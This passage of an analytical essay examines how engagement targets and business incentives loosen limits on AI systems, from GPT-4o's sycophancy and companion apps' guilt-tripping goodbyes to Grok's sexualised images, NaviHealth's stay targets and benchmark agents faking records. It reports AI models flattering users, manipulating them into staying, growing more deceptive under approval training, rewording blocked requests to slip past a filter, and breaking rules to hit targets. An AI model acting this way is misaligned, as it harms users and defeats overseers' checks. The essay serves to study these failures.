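5. Nobody counts the harms that the test doesn't record. If a man stops taking his medication because the chatbot agreed with him, and he comes back every day to talk about it, the test records a satisfied user.

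Holmström and Milgrom described this problem, and here engagement is the task that is easy to measure. But even a company that tries to measure harm can miss it. Suppose each of two versions goes to 100,000 people. The new one raises the number who return daily from 50,000 to 51,000, and the number who show signs of a mental health crisis from 70 to 84. If the versions were equally engaging and equally safe, chance would almost never produce the first difference, but it would produce the second more than one time in ten. The team would therefore see clear evidence of higher engagement but no clear evidence of harm. Among 800 million users, the same difference would mean 112,000 more people showing signs of a crisis.

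The starting figure of 70 in 100,000 is realistic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users after releasing a safer model in August 2025. The chatbot didn't necessarily cause those signs.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

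In the last stage of training, a model writes responses and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so rewarding thumbs-up ratings probably made the problem worse.

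The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

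The A/B tests were a weak check for flattery because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. A model that has learned to earn approval through flattery will do well in a test that counts approval. The expert testers' judgement didn't depend on those ratings, but OpenAI overrode it.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

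The update had crossed a limit OpenAI had already published. Fortune pointed out that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. But no release test enforced that rule. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and said it would give testers' impressions more weight and let some volunteers try certain models early.

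OpenAI's account supports both ignorance and incentives as explanations. The company lacked a test it needed, but it also had a warning and chose to rely on users' approval instead. A developer with no interest in growth might have made the same choice, because approval is a reasonable first measure of whether a chatbot is helpful.

### What reporters learned about user growth

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that by April 2025 the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important metric for the company. Engineers had built many versions of a ChatGPT update and compared them in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

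OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, people at the company had identified the fault before the release, and the lack of a formal test is a weaker excuse.

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also too flattering. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged this fault in "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it. HH's flattery was so crude that users mocked it within a weekend, but milder flattery could stay in the product for months.

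Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. The cases show that some people in crisis received dangerous encouragement, but not how many crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. In either case, a company that measures only usage will count its heaviest users as its best ones, even though they tend to be doing worse.

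In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 was less validating and better at recognising distress. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, announced friendlier personalities and, for adults, erotic conversations. The order of events suggests that the growth target influenced these decisions, though Altman's explanation was that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

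A Wall Street Journal report from December, reposted by Low (2025), describes renewed interest in training on user feedback. Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the method's worst effects and could now benefit from it. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o said the method had given daily use "a 'wow' bump". According to an extract from the same report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily on these signals had barely improved in science or reasoning. Engineers still kept using the signals, despite warnings from some staff.

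OpenAI missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Missing such a target gives a company more reason to bring back whatever attracted users before.

### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

Besides flattering users, a chatbot can hold their attention by making it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying it was leaving, although the abstract describes the goodbyes as real.

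Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. They counted 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%.

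Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast as evidence that an app's purpose influences its behaviour, but a single app can't establish that. The replies also don't prove that anyone designed them to keep users. A language model can pick up clingy behaviour from the human conversations in its training data, or from the description of the character it is playing.

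To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. (That experiment used a plainer neutral reply.)

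| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it's too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

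All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The reply that promised one more thing kept them longest, and it didn't significantly increase their intention to quit. A company that tested these replies on its users would keep that one and drop the one about grabbing the user's arm, because only tactics that users notice and resent make them want to quit.

Curiosity explained the effect of the teaser, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Greater enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

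The abstract's claim that engagement rose "up to 14×" sounds more dramatic than the times in the table. The teaser kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds, in one paid session with an unfamiliar chatbot. The experiments don't show whether these tactics bring people back over weeks, which would matter more to a company.

### Training models to win an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so its account can't isolate the effect of training for approval. El and Zou (2025) tested that effect more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of texts. El and Zou then trained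 each model to write more like the winners and to predict what the audience thought.

They compared each trained model with its original version and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content. In the head-to-head contests below, a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Type of falsehood | Share of texts before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
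| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more deceptive in five of the six cases, although they were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Both models also used more populist language in the election task and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

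The abstract's percentages are much larger because they are relative changes. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs one trained model's gain with another's falsehoods, so the table above uses the same model for both.

Some of the changes are small. Llama, for example, misrepresented the product in about three more pitches across roughly 1,000 products. Qwen made 40% more false claims in its sales pitches but hardly won more often, and Llama won on social media with less disinformation than before. Winning therefore didn't simply require more deception. Comparing these models with ones trained on randomly chosen texts would help show how much of the change comes from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training.

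The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou checked one result with people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but not that the false claims were the reason.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Training can loosen a chatbot's limits by accident, but companies also write down what they will permit. In August 2025, Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Global News's copy of the article.

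Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It later said including them had been an error. Senator Markey disputed this in a letter to Meta. He wrote that the document repeatedly used imagined conversations with children as examples, and that Meta didn't change it until Reuters made its contents public.

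The document is good evidence of what Meta allowed but much weaker evidence of why, because the published passages don't mention engagement. Several departments approved the rules, so they can't be blamed on one careless employee, though reviewers can miss a bad passage in a long document. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and version of the standards. Those drafts could show whether Meta had relaxed a stricter rule, who asked for the change and what reason they gave.

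### How xAI loosened Grok's limits on sexual content

There is more evidence about motives at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk repeatedly promoted a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with Grok, in meetings in 2025. Two people described these meetings to the reporters.

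Over the same months, xAI relaxed its approach to sexual material. It had told staff who reviewed Grok's output to skip such content so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to make it, but that rule had changed by the summer. The company also asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing content. It released a flirtatious companion called Ani, with instructions to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Another companion had instructions to create a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now".

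The reporters obtained the waiver and the companions' instructions, so those parts of their account are documented. The instructions include a written order to use emotion to keep users engaged, which De Freitas and colleagues' study of goodbyes lacked. Other claims come from former employees and other insiders, some anonymous. They said that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal sexual pictures, and that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Musk, xAI and X didn't answer the newspaper's detailed questions.

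In December 2025, xAI built its image editor into X and opened it to everyone with an account. Users soon began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that between 29 December and 8 January Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

These figures are extrapolated from a sample. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued*, the researchers examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million posts with images and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Sampling error alone means the total number of such images could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers didn't establish whether the images were illegal or whether the people in them had consented.

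Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. A team watching downloads would have seen excellent results in the weeks when the harm was greatest. The scandal also gave Grok a lot of publicity, so the rise doesn't show how many people wanted the undressing tool.

Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed any flaw that let users get past its rules. On 9 January, xAI limited image tools on X to paying users, although Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still offered them free. The following week, the company said it had blocked edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing. The Washington Post found that users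 in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app.

### The lawsuits over Grok

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the AI business formerly called xAI over images generated by Grok. They are the first US states to sue over the images, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. SpaceX had bought xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

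The states allege that the companies left out safeguards other developers use and misled consumers about what Grok would block. Virginia also alleges that the companies profited by charging for the image tools, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Its investigators say that when Grok blocked one of their requests, it identified the words that had triggered the filter and drafted a version that would pass. Virginia wants the companies to give up any gains from these practices and pay penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

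SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok, and that it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse. X blamed users who deliberately broke its terms and tried to get around the safeguards. The company had already taken that position in court in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

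Private suits are also under way. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that on 28 September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images or move it to Texas. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether the company did anything wrong. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that in August another proposed class action alleged that xAI trained Grok on abusive images Grok had made. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images of herself, and the company denies liability. The claims that the companies knowingly profited from abuse remain allegations.

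### The case for fewer restrictions

Looser limits can be better for users. In 2020, OpenAI's staff debated whether to let the companion app Replika keep using the company's technology, and some argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. An adult who writes an erotic story with a chatbot generally harms nobody else. That makes it easy to defend Musk's stated rule for Grok in the United States, which permits some nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film.

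Taking a feature away can also hurt people. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which Replika users described something like grief after the app removed erotic roleplay. They also cite research in which companions relieved loneliness. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, some users said the safer model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

Every filter refuses some people it should have helped. Suppose a chatbot gets a million questions about drug doses, and 1,000 of them come from people who would use the answer to hurt themselves. A filter that blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest stops 900 dangerous answers, but it also refuses 49,950 harmless questions from people such as nurses, carers and worried parents. That may be worth it when lives are at stake, but the same filter would be hard to justify for a milder danger.

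Engagement metrics help detect needless refusals, because users may press thumbs-down or leave when a chatbot wrongly refuses them. A live test therefore captures much of the harm from needless refusals, but very little of the harm from answers the chatbot should have withheld. A company that relies on such tests will tend to loosen its limits, even where it should tighten them.

The argument that adults should be free to choose doesn't apply to children, or to women whom strangers digitally undress in photographs. It also doesn't justify an app pressuring people to stay after they say they want to leave. Flattery is harder to judge, because many people choose and enjoy it. OpenAI now lets customers pick a personality for ChatGPT, including a "candid" one, but people who are losing touch with reality may be the least likely to choose it.

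## How do businesses that use AI push it past its intended use?

OpenAI and xAI loosened limits on their own chatbots, but many AI systems run inside other companies. These operators can save on wages and speed up work by using a system beyond its limits. If something then goes wrong, they can often blame the software or the employee who was supposed to be watching it.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen 1,000 loan applications, and the system wrongly rejects 20 of them. A reviewer who costs $40 an hour and checks ten applications an hour would cost the bank $4,000 and catch half of these mistakes. If each mistake costs the bank $100 in lost business and the applicant $2,000, the reviewer saves the bank $1,000 and the applicants $20,000. The bank would save $3,000 by dropping the review, although the bank and the applicants together would be $17,000 better off with it.

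### Uber's test cars

In 2018, Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona. It had developed the driving system itself, so it was developer and operator at once. On the night of 18 March, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

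- The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.
- It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason.
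- When that second was over, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard if braking would only soften a crash.
- The test driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's self-driving software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to teach test drivers to look out for pedestrians doing this, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber still ran the cars on city streets at up to 45 mph, day and night, and relied on the driver to make up for what the software couldn't do.

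The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brakes, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize if both systems sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre that restaged the crash on a track also found that a standard Volvo would have missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

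The technical problem was real, but Uber could solve it. After the crash, it moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. When testing resumed nine months later, Volvo's automatic emergency braking system remained active.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, a driver watched the road while a colleague noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to take and gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that allowed it to increase the number of test cars. This is the clearest evidence of an incentive in the case, because the same staff can keep twice as many cars on the road with one person in each.

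The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. A second person might also have missed the pedestrian, since the colleague's main job had been to take notes, but few employees would watch television for 40 minutes with a co-worker in the next seat.

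Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, they caught 18 drivers using phones, dismissed nine and retrained nine. The division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. In Rasmussen's account of drift, uneventful trips like these hide the loss of each layer of defence. They also weaken the remaining layer, human supervision, because people watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it.

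The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing causes, and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, so the driver, whom Uber had put in the car as a safeguard, was the only one held criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

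### Tesla's driver assistance

Uber chose the roads for its test drivers, but Tesla sells its driver assistance to the public, so customers decide where to use it, within the restrictions Tesla builds in. These systems steer and keep a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road constantly. Tesla has a commercial reason to let drivers use them in as many places as possible, and subscriptions to its self-driving software count towards Musk's pay award.

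The NTSB found that the drivers in two Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, had been inattentive and had relied too much on the automation. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to monitor drivers' attention better and to stop their systems from working in conditions they weren't designed for. Limiting a system to suitable roads would prevent a good deal of misuse, but it would give customers less for their money. The NTSB later added that names such as "Autopilot" can increase public confusion about how much a car can do.

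The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, reached a similar view of Autopilot. When it closed an investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that was enough. The trade site Electrek reports that the agency has since moved a separate investigation, into driving in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek describes this as one step from a forced recall of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software.

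Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes an April 2019 crash in which George McGee drove a Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury held McGee mainly responsible but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

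Tesla has appealed, maintaining that the car had no design defects and that state law doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a driver's error, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, so it is unclear how much a stricter Autopilot would have helped. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stresses how Tesla presented the system's abilities and blames its "reckless and unsafe deployment".

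In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments with the appeals court, and Electrek notes that those arguments overlap with a failed state bill to limit manufacturers' liability.

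The jury blamed Tesla in part for how people used its product, but the verdict doesn't establish why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot where it did. The company may have wanted more sales, or it may have believed that a driver with an imperfect assistant is still safer than a driver without one.

### A forecast that became a target

An operator can also leave the software as it is and change what staff do with the results. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, works for UnitedHealth and other American insurers, managing the care of patients who are leaving hospital. Its program nH Predict compares a patient with six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. UnitedHealth describes it as a planning aid, and knowing a likely discharge date does help a family arrange home care in time.

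Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the program in 2023, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They explain that NaviHealth originally sold its services by offering insurers a share in any savings, so both NaviHealth and the insurers gained from shorter stays. Nursing homes had the opposite incentive. For decades, many kept patients as long as they could, and some billed for care that nobody needed.

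STAT found that NaviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the program projected, and later within 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's award entry describes the 1% as an overall target and says employees who missed it could lose their jobs (Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*).

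An overall target lets one patient stay longer if others leave sooner. Suppose a case manager has ten patients, each with a predicted stay of 15 days, and the target allows a total of 1.5 extra days for all ten. If one of them gets an infection and needs ten more days, the other nine must leave a combined 8.5 days early. Even if the program's forecast is right on average, the target creates pressure to discharge the other patients early when one has a complication.

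Such a target also makes the forecast harder to check. If staff end stays on the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate in the records, whether or not the patients had recovered. When STAT published its first article, NaviHealth had released no study of how well the program performs.

Dolores Millam, who had UnitedHealthcare insurance, broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the program predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted end of her stay, when she still needed round-the-clock help and a hoist to move. She stayed for nearly three months and was billed almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full.

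UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that NaviHealth uses nH Predict to refuse care. In its account, care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. They pass doubtful cases to a medical director, a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the predictions to help decide when to review a case, although the company says the schedule depends on their clinical judgement.

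One of STAT's cases is hard to reconcile with this. Frances Walter, 85, had a shattered shoulder and was covered by a different insurer that also used NaviHealth. According to records STAT obtained, a NaviHealth medical director cited the predicted 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified for care. That was in 2019, and a single case can't show how the company's doctors usually decide.

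UnitedHealth's account and STAT's could also both be largely true. Doctors may sign every refusal and apply the proper criteria, while a target for coordinators determines which patients are reviewed and how early. An operator can make the software's advice binding in this way without letting the software make the decisions.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Federal Medicare law has pre-empted most of their claims, but the court must still decide whether the company broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase can't be attributed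 to the program alone, because NaviHealth made other changes when it took over the work.

The court did not decide whether the program makes coverage decisions. But it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about coordinators' pay and performance reviews, the savings it expected from buying NaviHealth, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. These records could show whether staff had a target and what happened to those who missed it. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the program's data or source code, so the case may reveal more about how managers used the predictions than about how accurate they were.

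The case will not reach a verdict soon. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows the two sides arguing in August about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

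### Coding agents that no longer ask

Workers sometimes remove the human check on an AI without orders from their managers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can tell it to stop asking, which saves time and lets them do something else while it works.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Taken alone, this increase looks like a drift toward less oversight.

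But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that people learn to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. If so, they differ from the driver in Tempe, who was supposed to supervise in the same way but had stopped watching.

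The two trends don't prove that supervision is as good as before. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Once the agent stops asking, people can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if people caught fewer mistakes. The people who interrupt may also not be the ones who turned off the approval requests. And users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

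To tell whether people have learned to supervise an agent well or have drifted into carelessness, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group let through. They could plant a few harmless errors in the agent's work and count how many people noticed. How much supervision an agent needs also depends on what it can do. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its business customers' agents appear to be irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million. Skipping approval for the other actions may be sensible.

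### Cheating through a machine

A manager who wants a forbidden result may find it easier to give a machine a goal than to ask an employee to break a rule. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in Nature in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it for money. A higher number earned more, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the roll themselves, while others had a machine do it and told the machine how to behave in one of three ways:

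- They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".
- They chose a set of example reports, honest or dishonest, for the machine to learn from.
- They moved a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the roll themselves. The share fell to roughly three-quarters with written rules and to about half with examples. Only 12% to 16% of those who used the dial chose complete honesty. The pattern was similar whether people had to use the machine or could choose to.

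The likely reason is that people using the dial don't have to spell out the lie. They can turn it towards profit and leave the method to the machine, without writing a rule such as "if 2, report 6" that would make them aware of what they were ordering. Another possible explanation is that a dial encourages people to try the middle, and some of them may not have thought of a setting slightly towards profit as an instruction to cheat.

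The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, then gave these to both human agents and language models such as GPT-4. People didn't consistently ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. But when the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, the models usually obeyed, while human agents obeyed less than half the time, even though refusing cost them money. An employer who replaces staff with such a model therefore also loses the people who would have refused to cheat.

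A general reminder to behave ethically did little to reduce cheating. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll, placed in the user's instructions, but in practice the user who wants the AI to cheat would have to add it.

The stakes were a few coins and nobody visibly lost anything, so the exact rates won't carry over to a hospital or a bank. Companies also have auditors and lawyers, and developers have since replaced the models. The finding that vague instructions produce more dishonesty is more likely to hold up, because it concerns people and doesn't depend on which model they use. People also cheated more through machines in a second task, in which they reported income for tax.

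### Agents with a performance target

In the die-roll task, the person wanted or at least allowed a dishonest result. An operator who wants honest work may still set a target that an agent can reach only, or most easily, by breaking a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for this, called ODCV-Bench.

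It has 40 scenarios in which an agent does a multi-step job on a simulated computer. The agent's success depends on a performance measure of the kind businesses use. In one scenario, the agent schedules trucks that deliver vaccines, and nearly all the deliveries must arrive on time. The drivers need rest breaks, but false records can fool the program that checks the breaks.

Each scenario has a "mandated" version, in which the agent is ordered to achieve the result, and an "incentivised" version, in which it is told only that its performance will count and is left to find out that breaking the rule would help. Having both versions helps distinguish an agent that obeys a bad order from one that chooses to break the rule on its own.

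Li, Fung and colleagues tested 12 leading models of the time. The share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 1.3% for the best model to 71.4% for the worst, and nine of the 12 fell between 30% and 50%. The worst was also one of the most capable, so better reasoning alone didn't prevent violations. When the researchers later showed the models their own actions, the models often rated them as wrong, so the violations came from putting the target first rather than from lacking the relevant knowledge.

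An operator's sales or delivery target can therefore lead an agent to break rules even though nobody asked it to. The operator can then say, perhaps truthfully, that it instructed the agent to follow the rules. The reported target at NaviHealth affected human staff in a similar way, but nurses who object can refuse or talk to a reporter, and several did.

The rates are not forecasts. The researchers wrote every scenario so that the agent would gain by cheating and the checks would be weak, whereas most office tasks give an agent no such reason to cheat. Other AI models scored the runs, which may have introduced errors. The agents might also have behaved differently if they had recognised that they were being tested. The twelve models date from 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. The wide gap between the best model and the others still shows that developers could already train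 an agent to resist this pressure, and that an operator's choice of model makes a large difference.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two restrictions

Uber and NaviHealth could change how they used a system without asking anyone. But a customer whose contract forbids a use has to break the contract, change supplier or persuade the developer to lift the restriction. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to persuade Anthropic to lift restrictions on its Claude models, which the department was using on classified networks under an agreement worth up to $200 million.

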